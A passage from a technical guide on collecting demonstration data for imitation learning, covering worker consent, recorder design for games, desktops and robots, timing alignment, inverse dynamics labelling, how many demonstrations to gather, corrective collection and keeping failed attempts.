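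Other countries treat employees' consent differently. Under European and British data-protection law, consent at work rarely counts as freely given, because people can lose their jobs for refusing, so an employer has to rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. Mondaq's *Between The Lines Of Consent* contrasts this with China, which like India allows some processing for staff management without consent, and with California, which gives employees strict rights over their data. Consent is easier to defend for a freelancer who applies to film chores at home, because they are freer to refuse.

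Companies appear to take such differences into account. The American delivery firm DoorDash pays couriers to film household tasks through an app called Tasks, but did not launch the app in California, New York, Seattle or Colorado. The Israeli report *האנשים שמצלמים את חייהם*, from Kikar HaShabbat, notes that these places regulate privacy and gig work more strictly, and suggests that the industry may be choosing locations for that reason.

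According to the same report, terms of use sometimes let companies keep footage indefinitely, and workers who asked how to have theirs deleted did not always get a clear answer. A company can delete a video from its own servers, but it may already have sold copies, and deleting the video does not remove its effect on a policy already trained on it. The demonstrator needs to know this before recording, along with the purpose, the likely buyers and the date after which withdrawal will have no effect.

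## Recording what the person saw and did

A recording made for behaviour cloning should contain the observations the policy will receive when it runs and the actions it can take. If the demonstrator relies on anything else, the policy cannot reproduce the choices that depend on it.

Suppose that FindCave players have the sound on and hear zombies in a cave behind a hill. The cave is to the left in half of the episodes and to the right in the other half, and the hill looks the same in both. BEDD's observations contain only images, so a policy trained on them can do no better than turn left or right with equal probability, however many recordings there are. A policy without memory also chooses again at every step, so it may keep turning back and forth in front of the hill. Muting the game before recording would be easy and would remove the problem.

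### What the player saw

Milani and colleagues describe BEDD's recorder only as a closed-source modification of Minecraft. It was probably the recorder OpenAI had built for an earlier Minecraft project, since both produce five-minute clips, a separate text file of actions and three-word aliases for the contractors. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe that recorder in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*.

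The VPT contractors played in a window of 1280 by 760 pixels. The recorder saved each frame at 640 by 360, which is also BEDD's resolution, and VPT shrank it again to 128 by 128 for its neural network. A cave mouth ten pixels wide on the player's screen is one pixel wide in the network's input. The team picked 128 because it was the smallest size at which the game's menus were still legible, but distant caves may need a higher resolution. A player who walks straight to a cave on the horizon may be responding to something missing from the policy's input.

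The brightness settings also differed. The recorder fixed brightness at 0, Minecraft's default, while the environment where the trained agents played used 2, a common setting in online videos. A cave entrance that looks black in a contractor's recording might have visible rock walls in the test.

Frames captured from the game don't include the mouse pointer, because the operating system draws it on top of the game. VPT's environment therefore adds a pointer to the frame whenever a menu is open. Without one, a policy dragging planks across the crafting grid would have to infer the pointer's position from its past mouse movements.

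The recorded controls also have to match the agent's. A player can find a recipe by typing its name into a search box, but VPT's agent cannot type arbitrary letters and has to browse with the mouse, so recordings of typed searches are of little use to it. VPT's list of keys also lacks Escape, which BEDD's players used to finish, so anyone who builds on VPT, as BEDD's own training example does, has to add a way to quit.

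A team can safely record more than the policy will receive if it keeps the extra data out of the policy's input. For instance, VPT's environment provides the contents of the inventory, which Baker and colleagues used only for tracking. In a waterfall recording, the same information would show whether the player emptied a bucket.

### Native controls

Games are the easiest case, because one program draws the picture and receives the key presses. Minecraft runs at twenty steps a second, called ticks. At each tick, the VPT recorder shrinks the picture, adds it to a video file and writes the keys and mouse movement to a text file. Every five minutes it uploads both, along with a file describing the state of the game. Contractors can't change the graphics settings, and each has a private storage area so that nobody can overwrite anyone else's work.

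BEDD's published totals are easy to check. At 20 steps a second, 361 hours give

$$361 \times 3{,}600 \times 20 = 25{,}992{,}000$$

pairs, which matches the 26 million reported. Most of the videos take up about 4 megabits a second, or 1.8 gigabytes an hour. That comes to 650 gigabytes, against a reported 651. Such sums would expose a missing batch or a wrong frame rate, but they can't catch a single bad file. In one FindCave episode the video runs past the three-minute limit while the action labels cover only 20 seconds, so more than 3,600 pictures have about 400 actions between them. A recorder can compare the two counts before it uploads anything.

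The VPT recorder saves mouse movements exactly, although the agent can only choose among 11 sizes of movement along each axis. These sizes are closer together for small movements than for large ones, which helped the agent with crafting in early experiments. Movements are rounded to these sizes after recording, so another team can round the same data differently.

The main cost of recording is the software. Baker and colleagues spent about $160,000 on contractors, but only about $90,000 of that paid for the 4,500 hours behind their published results. The rest went to recorder bugs and abandoned ideas. Before hiring anyone, a team can make a few trial recordings, replay the saved actions in the test environment, and check that the view turns as it does in the video.

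### Computer work

Office software comes from many makers, so the recorder has to run outside it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer, under Windows, macOS or Ubuntu. It saves the mouse and keyboard signals, a video of the screen, and the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's description of buttons and text fields for aids such as screen readers. The demonstrator then reviews and edits the recording and submits it with a description of the task. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps.

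The steps are far fewer than the raw events. Suppose someone moves the pointer to a spreadsheet cell, clicks, types "total" and saves with Ctrl+S. The log might contain 50 pointer movements, 2 mouse-button events and 14 key events. AgentNet's rules reduce these to three actions: a click at a position, a piece of text and a keyboard shortcut. The rules keep only the start and end of each pointer movement, add up successive turns of the scroll wheel, and join single letters into strings.

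Each action then needs a matching frame. For a click, AgentNet's software starts at the moment when the pointer began to move and searches backwards for a suitable frame. In the frame just before the click, the pointer is already on the button, so a policy trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be. It would then fail as soon as it had to move the pointer itself.

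Recordings of drawing programs need the pointer's path, because a freehand curve stored only as a start and an end becomes a straight line. Dropping the path does no harm when someone just presses Save. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the whole video at 30 frames a second, with a log of input events accurate to the millisecond. Their recordings cover about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs. Other teams can later convert them to screenshots and clicks, which would not be enough to recover the path if the video had not been kept. The paper leaves testing whether full video trains better agents to future experiments. The recordings also total only 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task, so they are of little use for long tasks.

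A recorder can also keep the exact time of each event instead of assigning it to a tick. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) built such a recorder for desktop games, and 14 people used it to record 335 hours of play in a month. Exact times preserve the order of two keys pressed 20 milliseconds apart, which a 50-millisecond tick can merge. Pauses are recorded as gaps between timestamps instead of blank steps. With a BEDD episode in this format, a training program could skip the empty steps without losing the player's hesitation before quitting.

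None of these recorders captures what the demonstrator was thinking. When Wang and colleagues trained models on AgentNet's pictures and actions alone, the success rate on a benchmark of computer tasks was 4.4%. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning to precede each action. Their best model reached 45%, but it was also much larger, so the added reasoning does not explain the whole gain. Claude was also given the action it had to explain, and the demonstrator may have had other reasons for it. Demonstrators could supply their real reasons by talking through their work as they do it, but this would slow the demonstrations.

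### Robots under remote control

In the simplest form of teleoperation, the operator moves a small arm, the leader, by hand. Software reads the leader's joint angles and sends them to a second arm, the follower, which does the task. The recorder saves the follower's camera images and joint readings together with the commands. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for this kind of work. The parts for the cheapest manipulator it supports cost about €225, and those for ALOHA, a two-armed system, cost about €21,000. The library's shared file format stores the frame rate, sensor types and robot details with the data.

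Operators can also wear a virtual-reality headset. A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI watched men in China steer humanoid robots this way to open fridges, sweep up rubbish and move pillows. If the headset shows only the robot's camera images, the operator works from the same images as the policy. An operator standing beside the robot can lean over to look behind the gripper, but the policy will have to close the gripper without that view.

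Teleoperation has the advantage that the robot has carried out every movement in the dataset, but the movements are often clumsy. *RDGen* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists jitter, delay, hesitation and corrective motions as noise in such data. Corrective motions may not belong on that list, because a policy that drifts off course needs examples of how to recover.

Teleoperation is also slow. Choi and colleagues compare their month of game recording with DROID, a robot dataset of similar scale that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI.

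### Recording people without a robot

Nai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HuMI*, teach a humanoid robot from recordings made while the robot is elsewhere. The demonstrator holds two grippers, each with a camera and a position tracker, and wears three more trackers on the waist and feet. The grippers and trackers fit in a backpack. The published protocol for a new room is short:

1. Follow the trackers' prompts to build a map of the room, which takes one or two minutes.
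2. If necessary, calibrate the grippers' opening width and synchronise the cameras' clocks.
3. Start the cameras by voice and the trackers from a laptop, perform the task, and stop the recording. The start and end of the video mark the episode.
4. During the task, watch a live preview of the robot in the same pose and change any movement that it could not make.
5. Repeat the task in the same room.

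Software then synchronizes the recordings, uses printed markers in the cameras' view to measure how far the grippers are open, and saves the body movements with the matching robot joint angles.

The preview is needed because the robot is about 130 cm tall and cannot follow every adult movement. Scaling the movements down would leave its hands in the wrong place relative to the objects. Of 20 recordings of kneeling to pick up a toy made without the preview, the robot could have followed only 6 from beginning to end. With the preview, demonstrators kept the grasping hand an average of 91 cm from the pelvis instead of 77, and the infeasible poses disappeared. The policy trained on preview-guided recordings succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for a policy trained without them. Using only the hand positions gave no successes in 10 attempts, because the same hand position can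 occur in both a squat and a stoop.

Nai and colleagues also compared HuMI with a teleoperation system, TWIST2, on the task of drawing a sword from its scabbard. In 15 minutes, experienced users produced 60 valid demonstrations with HuMI and 18 with TWIST2. With equal demonstration time, about 22 minutes, policies trained on HuMI data succeeded 85% of the time and those trained on TWIST2 data 50%. The developers ran these tests themselves on a single model of robot, but the gap is large, and people plausibly work faster when they don't have to keep a robot upright. HuMI's main weakness is its tracking, which can drift or drop out in dim rooms or rooms with bare surfaces.

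Zhu and colleagues point out that a head camera moves with the wearer, that fingers disappear behind objects, and that the video contains no measurement of force or contact. A video of someone folding a paper napkin does not show how hard they pulled, which decides whether the napkin tears. Some companies therefore add gloves or exoskeletons. These record more about the movement, but they also make the wearer move more like a robot.

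### Recovering actions from video

Head-camera footage and most online video come with no record of actions. An inverse dynamics model fills in the missing actions by estimating each one from the frames before and after it. It estimates $p(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ using the whole clip, whereas a policy with memory has to estimate $\pi(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t)$ using only what has happened so far. For example, if a player is about to turn left at a fork, a policy can predict the turn only from the player's inferred intention, while an inverse dynamics model can use the next few frames, in which the view swings to the left.

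OpenAI's VPT applied this idea on a large scale in 2022. Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of contractor recordings. On held-out recordings, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, then trained a policy on those labels by behaviour cloning. The policy learned to chop down trees and build crafting tables, though it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The team estimates that about 100 hours of recordings, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of its results.

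At 90.6% accuracy, about one label in eleven is wrong, and accuracy may be lower on web videos made with other settings than on the contractors' recordings. More training data cannot remove every error, because some actions hardly change what appears on screen. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), a study of inverse dynamics in games, gives the example of a player who steers while the car is up against a wall. Effects can also be delayed, as when the camera keeps moving after the player has let go of the controls.

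VPT's model worked only for Minecraft. Choi and colleagues trained one for many games, for about $800 in computing costs, and used it to label over 1,000 hours of YouTube video. Others have built models for office software. The model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) infers an action from two consecutive screenshots, and the one in p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* uses ten screenshots, taken at five per second. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used the AgentNet recording tool to collect training data for a model that finds clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in unlabelled screen videos.

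Copying text may change nothing on the screen, so a pair of screenshots often cannot show that it happened. The model described in Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* processes minutes of video, so it can infer the copy from a later paste. The company trained it on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video, or 275 labelled hours for each recorded hour, compared with about 36 for VPT.

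Standard Intelligence then compared policies trained on the inferred labels with policies trained on the contractors' real ones. The policies trained on inferred labels were better at hitting targets and operating interfaces but learned typing more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. The test does not isolate the effect of label quality, because the contractor data ran out early and the two collections contain different videos. It does suggest that many imperfect labels can produce better results than a much smaller number of exact ones, at least for mouse tasks.

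Recovering robot commands from videos of people is harder than recovering key presses from gameplay videos, because the person filmed never gave a robot command. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns the human video into a synthetic video of a robot doing the same thing, then uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's joint commands. This model places the wrists less accurately than software that reconstructs the person's hands, so the method corrects the wrists afterwards. The model also learned from teleoperated recordings, so the approach still needs some teleoperation, though less.

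### Clocks, delays and missing frames

A recorder that writes a picture and an action at the same tick needs no further alignment. Separate devices have separate clocks, which rarely agree. In HuMI, the camera and the tracker on each gripper turn together, and both measure how fast they are turning. The software slides one curve of rotation speed along the other until they match best, which means choosing the shift $\delta$ that maximises

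$$\sum_t \omega_{\text{camera}}(t+\delta)\,\omega_{\text{tracker}}(t).$$

The alignment uses the speed of rotation, not its direction, so the angle at which each device sits on the gripper doesn't matter. A single time shift may not be enough for a long session, because a clock that runs 0.005% faster than the other gains 0.18 seconds in an hour. Aligning each episode separately avoids most of this error.

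Delays within the recorder are less obvious. If the log timestamps every key press 100 milliseconds late, a player who pours water exactly ten seconds into an episode will appear to do so at 10.1 seconds.

| | 20 steps a second | 30 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 50 ms | 33.3 ms |
| Step at which the player pours | 200 | 300 |
| Step that receives the label | 202 | 303 |
| Error | 2 steps | 3 steps |

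The picture at step 202 already shows water on the ledge, so the policy learns to pour when water is visible and may never start if the ledge is dry.

If the pictures are late instead, each action label is paired with a view from 100 milliseconds before the action. A policy trained on such pairs acts 100 milliseconds early when it receives its pictures promptly. This hardly matters for a waterfall, but a robot hand moving at half a metre a second would close 5 cm short of a cup.

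If the delay is constant, the team can shift the labels back by two or three steps. A delay of 75 milliseconds is one and a half steps at 20 steps a second, so correcting it properly requires the original timestamps. To measure the delay, the demonstrator can start each session with a sharp action that has an immediate visible effect, such as opening a menu or tapping a gripper on the table. Someone then counts the frames between the logged action and the change in the picture.

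The delay in the recordings also has to match the delay when the policy is used. Standard Intelligence's training data contained no lag, so the company worked to keep the time between capturing the screen and acting on it down to 11 milliseconds.

Missing frames cause a timing error that grows during the recording. Suppose a recorder drops one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second, and the training program calculates each frame's time from its number. After five minutes, 90 frames are missing and the labels are three seconds out of step with the video. Saving a timestamp with every frame prevents this.

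### What the numbers in an action mean

Even accurately timed actions are ambiguous unless the dataset defines its units and reference points. In Minecraft, mouse values are relative, and the same movement turns the player's head or moves the pointer, depending on whether a menu is open. AgentNet records clicks as absolute positions on screens that range from 720p to 4K. A click at (1200, 650) is near the bottom right corner of a 1280 by 720 screen but in the upper left of a 3840 by 2160 screen. Teams can store the screen size with each click or record positions as fractions of the screen, as *Watch and Learn* does by dividing each axis into 1,000 parts.

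Robot data must also distinguish the commanded position from the one the robot achieved. Suppose an operator is wiping a table and moves the leader arm to a position that would put the sponge one centimetre below the tabletop. The follower arm cannot reach that position, so it presses the sponge against the table. If the dataset stores the follower's achieved positions as the actions, a policy trained on it will move the sponge to the tabletop but apply almost no pressure.

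HuMI's experiments show how much these conventions can matter. Its policy issues movements in short batches, each measured from a starting pose, and the robot lags slightly behind. If a new batch starts from the hand's actual position, the hand jerks backwards as the batch begins. In a task that involved tossing a toy into a container, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts when batches started from the hand's actual position, and in 15 of 20 when they started from where the hand should have been. For the pelvis, which the cameras do not show, using fixed positions in the room gave no successes in 10 attempts at walking to a desk and cleaning it, while using positions relative to the start of each batch gave 15 in 20.

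The metadata has to state whether the recorded positions are commanded or achieved. A later user cannot reliably work this out from the numbers, because the two look almost the same until the robot moves fast or touches something.

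## Choosing how many demonstrations to collect and what they should cover

Twenty hours of recording is enough for well over a thousand demonstrations of folding a napkin. A team could record them all at one table, vary where the napkin lies at the start, visit more restaurants with different napkins, or hire more people to do the folding. These choices affect the policy differently, even though the hourly rate is the same.

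### More places or more repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of places, objects and repetitions separately, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. In one task, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and then puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the team trained policies by behaviour cloning.

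For the main comparison, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. It trained policies on 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 of these places and varied how many demonstrations it used from each. It then tested each policy in eight new places with new objects. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and a policy's score is the fraction of the available points it earned.

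The fraction of points lost fell steadily as the number of places $M$ rose. For the mouse task, the best-fitting curve is

$$1 - \text{score} \approx 1.263\,M^{-0.683}.$$

Doubling the number of places therefore removes about 38% of the lost points. For pouring water, it removes about a third.

Collecting more demonstrations in the same places improved scores at first, but scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place. That was about 400 in total with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32.

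Policies handled new objects more easily than new places. A policy trained on eight different bottles in one room scored above 0.8 with unfamiliar bottles in that room. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places. With a single room, using four bottles instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 rooms it made almost no difference (0.73 against 0.74). Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using one new object in each new place.

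The experiment did not test starting positions separately. The bottle stood at a random spot on the table, so 50 demonstrations in one room probably covered many starting positions too. Fifty demonstrations with the bottle always in the same spot would presumably be less useful. Both tasks have only two or three steps, and the team says harder tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

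*Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes filming each demonstration from more angles as another source of variety. This takes no extra time from the demonstrator.

### A plan for folding napkins

Suppose a team wants a robot to fold paper napkins in any restaurant. The closest task that Lin and colleagues tried was folding towels. They recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, and the policy succeeded in 87.5% of its attempts in new places. Four people collected the data for this and another task in one afternoon.

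To estimate the recording time, the team needs a rate. In *Learning to Stack* (2026), an operator recorded about 45 real demonstrations of stacking cubes in 30 minutes, resetting the cubes by hand each time. About 90% of the recordings in Lin's study were usable. If both figures hold for napkins, and the score follows the curve for the mouse task, the options are:

| Places | Usable demonstrations | Recording time | Predicted score in a new place |
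|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 5 h | 0.69 |
| 16 | 800 | 10 h | 0.81 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 20 h | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3,200 | 40 h | 0.93 |
| 128 | 6,400 | 79 h | 0.95 |

The predictions are rough. The curve is based on six points, none beyond 32 places, and Lin and colleagues report that the mouse policy for their recommended plan scored 0.93, not the predicted 0.88. Still, the table shows why 32 places is a sensible target. Going from 8 places to 32 takes 15 hours and adds about 0.19 to the score, while going from 32 to 128 takes another 59 hours and adds 0.07.

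To cover 32 restaurants, four people each visit eight. At each restaurant, one person records 56 folds of the restaurant's own napkins, moving and turning the napkin between folds. About 50 of the folds should be usable. Recording takes about 37 minutes per restaurant, or about five hours per person, plus travel. At BEDD's rate of $20 an hour, the recording costs about $400.

The team should also set aside eight other restaurants for testing and record no demonstrations there. After recording in the first eight training restaurants, it can train one policy on all eight and another on only four of them, then compare the two. If the policy trained on eight is no better, adding more restaurants probably won't help, and the team should look for faulty recordings or for information missing from the observations, such as how hard the person pulls.

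Fifty repetitions per restaurant make sense only because getting to a restaurant takes time. Generating a new Minecraft map for every episode takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to record two people building houses in the same village, except to see how builders differ.

Simulation can also make demonstrations faster to repeat. The operator in *Learning to Stack* recorded about 200 in half an hour in virtual reality, over four times the real-world rate. The team added 100 more that software generated from these, but the resulting policy completed the stack in only 3 of 30 simulated attempts. The experiment doesn't show why the policy failed so often.

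### ABC-130K: many tasks at one kind of table

ABC-130K, the open robot dataset mentioned earlier, varies the task instead of the place. Its 134,806 teleoperated episodes cover 195 tasks and total 3,553 hours (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*). All come from the same type of workstation, a table with two robot arms and white walls on three sides. Within each task, operators varied the objects and their starting arrangement.

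The walls go against Lin's advice, but they keep the background constant. This lets the policies learn fine movements without also having to cope with new rooms, and it reduces the effect of stray visual differences on the tests. Allshire and colleagues report that many of their policies also work outside the walls, at least in some settings.

The hours are spread unevenly:

| Category | Tasks | Hours | Hours per task |
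|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 67 | 793 | 12 |
| Precise placing, such as cards into holders | 39 | 736 | 19 |
| Folding | 36 | 883 | 25 |
| Inserting and removing | 19 | 441 | 23 |
| Using tools | 16 | 321 | 20 |
| Sorting | 8 | 205 | 26 |
| Tying and untying | 10 | 175 | 18 |

The differences within categories are larger. T-shirt folding takes up about 269 hours, or 30% of the folding category. An even split would give each of the 195 tasks 18 hours. About one in thirteen moments picked at random from the dataset for training will show T-shirt folding, so a user who wants a general policy may want to give the smaller tasks more weight.

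ABC-130K is mainly used as a starting point for other training. The team trained policies for four difficult tasks, such as taking a credit card out of a wallet and putting the cap on a pen. Policies pretrained on ABC-130K did better than those trained from scratch, and policies pretrained on 7,000 hours of the team's internal data did better still. This suggests that more varied data continues to help at this scale, though the number of hours may not be the only cause because the two collections may also differ in content.

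### More demonstrators

In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) compared the benefits of recording more people and recording in more places. One laboratory recorded 16 people in up to 16 scenes, doing tasks such as folding a T-shirt. When the team kept the total recording time at two hours in one scene, raising the number of people from 1 to 16 made the policy better at predicting a new person's hand movements. In another test, they kept the total at four hours and varied the number of both people and scenes. More scenes improved predictions for new people in new scenes, while extra people helped less as the number of scenes grew.

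The team tested how well models predicted hand movements in recordings, not how well robots performed. Lin and colleagues found that low prediction error often did not mean good performance on a real robot. Allshire and colleagues found that the two were correlated, so the measure may have some value. But extra demonstrators may help a shirt-folding robot less than they helped in this test, because the robot never has to predict a stranger's hand movements.

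Punamiya and colleagues used real robots to test how well human recordings from elsewhere add to a robot's own demonstrations. Eight hours of varied human recordings did little by themselves. When the team added two hours of recordings of people doing the task in a setting matched to the robot's, even two hours of the varied recordings became useful, and more of them helped further. A team that films people with head cameras should therefore do some of its filming where the robot will work.

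Allshire and colleagues found a better way to deal with differences between operators than keeping only the best one's recordings. They trained a policy on T-shirt recordings from all operators and included each operator's ID in the text that accompanied the recording. At test time, they could then ask for a particular operator's style.

The policy folded 8 of 10 shirts when given the ID of the most prolific operator, whose episodes averaged 59 seconds. It folded 5 when given the ID of a slower and less tidy operator, and the folds were worse. A policy trained without IDs folded 4, and one trained only on the prolific operator's 19.5 hours folded 2. Ten attempts are few, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But the quality of the folds also changed with the ID, which suggests the policy had learned to tell the operators apart.

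BEDD's users could try the same method with the contractors' aliases. A policy trained this way could learn from every builder's village houses and then imitate the builder with the best taste.

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with far more demonstrators. 12,227 people filmed 10,124 hours of their own work, and half of them contributed about 21 minutes or less. When the team put the episodes in random order, the last tenth of the hours added 356 new people but only about 84 of the 3,709 nouns in the written descriptions. Other teams can use this kind of count to decide when to stop collecting. For example, someone recording village houses could count new roof shapes or building materials. If the last tenth of the recordings adds almost none, more recordings of the same kind will mostly repeat what is already there.

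### Corrective demonstrations

All of these choices concern recordings of people doing the task well. The usual way to cover a policy's own mistakes is corrective collection:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy perform the task while a person watches, with the controls at hand.
3. When the policy gets into trouble, the person takes over and puts things right. They then finish the task or hand control back.
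4. Record the whole episode, and mark the part that the person controlled.
5. Add the recording to the dataset, retrain the policy, and repeat with the new version.

This is a form of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in the same paper where they discussed the quadratic bound. In their version, the demonstrator gives the correct action for every situation the policy reaches, even while the policy is in control. That is easy for a program but hard for a person, who would have to steer a robot that doesn't respond. Most robotics teams therefore let the person take over.

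The bound for the original method is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

$J$ and $T$ are as in the quadratic bound. $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The last term does not grow with $T$.

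In a waterfall episode of 1,680 steps, suppose the error rate is one in 10,000 and a player can correct each mistake within two seconds ($u = 40$ steps). Leaving out the constant, the extra loss is at most $40 \times 1{,}680 \times 0.0001 \approx 7$ steps. The quadratic bound for plain cloning is 282 steps at the same error rate. If a mistake is irreversible, such as falling into lava, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

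The theorem requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, about 67,000 in this example, while real projects run one or two. The bound explains why corrections should help, but a team can't use it to predict how much two rounds will achieve.

Allshire and colleagues used two rounds to teach a robot to fold a cardboard box. Their general policy could not do it at all. They recorded ten more hours of demonstrations under stricter instructions, so that all operators folded the box similarly, but the retrained policy still reached only 24%. It seemed to have learned the overall task but could not make the small adjustments needed along the way. More full demonstrations would probably have helped, but most of the recording time would have gone to parts the policy could already do.

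Each round of corrections took 1 to 1.5 hours. The person was in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. For retraining, the team drew 80% of the examples from the previous round's data, 10% from the new corrections and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. In the first round, a moment from a correction therefore counted about 2.3 times as much as any other moment from the new episodes, and in the second round 5.7 times as much.

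This mix worked better than using only the corrections. The team had recorded the original demonstrations inside the white walls and the corrections without them, so a policy trained on corrections alone could link the missing walls with corrective behaviour. Recording both in the same setting would avoid the problem.

*Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (Schreiber, Burdiek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler mix for a robot costing about €3,200. The robot fetches a sponge, scrubs a stain off a toilet seat, turns the sponge over with both hands, wipes the seat and puts the sponge away. The team trained the π0 model on 200 ordinary demonstrations of about 1.5 minutes each, then recorded 50 corrections of about two minutes each while that model was running. The corrections make up a fifth of the demonstrations and a quarter of the recording time.

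After training on all 250, π0 removed the stain completely in 60% of its 20 attempts. The success rate rose to 90% when a person moved the robot once if it got stuck and barely visible traces of the stain were allowed. Schreiber and colleagues did not test a policy trained without the 50 corrections, so the result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

The team also trained three other models on the same 250 demonstrations, and all of them did worse. The best of the three, π0.5, succeeded completely in 25% of its attempts. The corrections may have given π0 an advantage, because they covered the situations where π0 had gone wrong. A team that changes to another model should probably expect to collect new corrections.

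### Asking remote workers for other actions

A demonstration records one action for each situation, even if others would have been just as good. If a robot has to put away two cubes, it can start with either, but the recording shows only one order. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) collects the missing alternatives over the internet.

An expert first records demonstrations by controlling the robot as usual. Software then picks out the decision points in each recording, such as the moment before a grasp, and rebuilds the scene as a 3D model on a web page. Remote workers move a simulated arm to another position that would also be a good next step. A researcher checks each suggestion, and the policy trains on the original actions and the suggestions that pass. The real robot does not carry out the suggestions.

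The team recruited 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm. A typical suggestion took 7 to 12 seconds, and the researchers accepted between 51% and 98% of suggestions, depending on the task. Policies that choose the arm's next position succeeded 39% of the time with only the original action at each decision point and 74% of the time with ten actions, averaged over five tasks and several dataset sizes. The gain was especially large for sorting the two cubes, where success with 50 recordings rose from 36% to 92%.

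The suggestions also helped policies that control the whole movement. Adding CrowdMAPS recordings, with ten suggested actions per decision point, to a set of ordinary demonstrations gave an average score of 73, compared with 53 for adding more expert demonstrations. Both used about the same amount of robot time, but CrowdMAPS needed about 1.5 times as much human time to reach the same performance. It therefore makes most sense where robots are scarce and labour is cheap.

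CrowdMAPS adds actions for situations already in the dataset, whereas corrective demonstrations add new situations. A policy that follows a suggestion no robot has carried out may reach a situation that is missing from the recordings. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only suggestions that fitted one chosen strategy per task. That works for cubes, but it would be a serious restriction for a village house, where the policy should also learn the variety of good strategies. The web page also needs a 3D model of every object, which makes the method hard to use in a cluttered kitchen.

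### Whether to keep failures

Teams that collect demonstrations usually discard failed attempts, since behaviour cloning would copy them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leads reward models to give rewards that are too high, because a model trained mostly on successes cannot recognise subtle failures. They tested three reward models on a video in which a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In a second video, two of the models kept raising their rewards while the robot spilled nuts beside a plate. The models' rankings also agreed less with human judgements on harder tasks.

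Tian and colleagues then gave examples of failures to one of the models, GVL, which prompts GPT-5 to score a video. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking up or pushing an object, but was not enough for tasks such as using a tool. Also supplying a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

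The team put these examples in the prompt and did not retrain the model. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so failures from other tasks might help less. The experiment supports keeping failures of the task at hand, but it provides less evidence on whether a large general collection of failures would be worth building.

Failures can be much harder to collect for a robot than for a language model, which can produce thousands of bad answers safely. A robot has to spill real water or break a real glass, and some failures could injure someone. Developers can instead make artificial failures from successful recordings, for example by shuffling the frames, but one of the three reward models had trained on such failures and still rated failures too highly. Another proposal is to have reward models estimate their own uncertainty, but Tian and colleagues argue that a model that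 has only seen successes cannot learn how often it wrongly approves a failure.

They mainly ask teams to stop throwing away data from failures that happen during testing and everyday operation, which seems right because the robot time is already paid for and storage is cheap. They do not ask teams to cause accidents on purpose.

Collectors must label the failures, however, and keep them apart from the demonstrations used for cloning. If the person pulls too hard and tears the napkin in two out of ten recordings, a policy that matches the data perfectly will also tear about one napkin in five. When Song and colleagues replaced the remote workers' suggestions with random variations of the expert's actions, average success fell from 74% to 43%. On a task that required precise insertion, policies trained with these variations got worse with more data, falling from 88% success with 40 recordings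 to 52% with 60. Random variations differ from human failures, but these results show that adding wrong actions can cancel out the benefit of extra recordings.

Corrective collection produces labelled failures with little extra work. When the person takes over, they mark the moment they judged the policy to be in trouble. A team can use the preceding seconds as a failure example for a reward model and leave them out of the policy's training data. The box-folding mix described above draws a tenth of its examples from the parts of new episodes that the policy controlled. Those parts can include the seconds before a takeover, so anyone who adopts the mix should consider removing those seconds first.

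## Marking episodes, outcomes and steps, and finding faulty recordings

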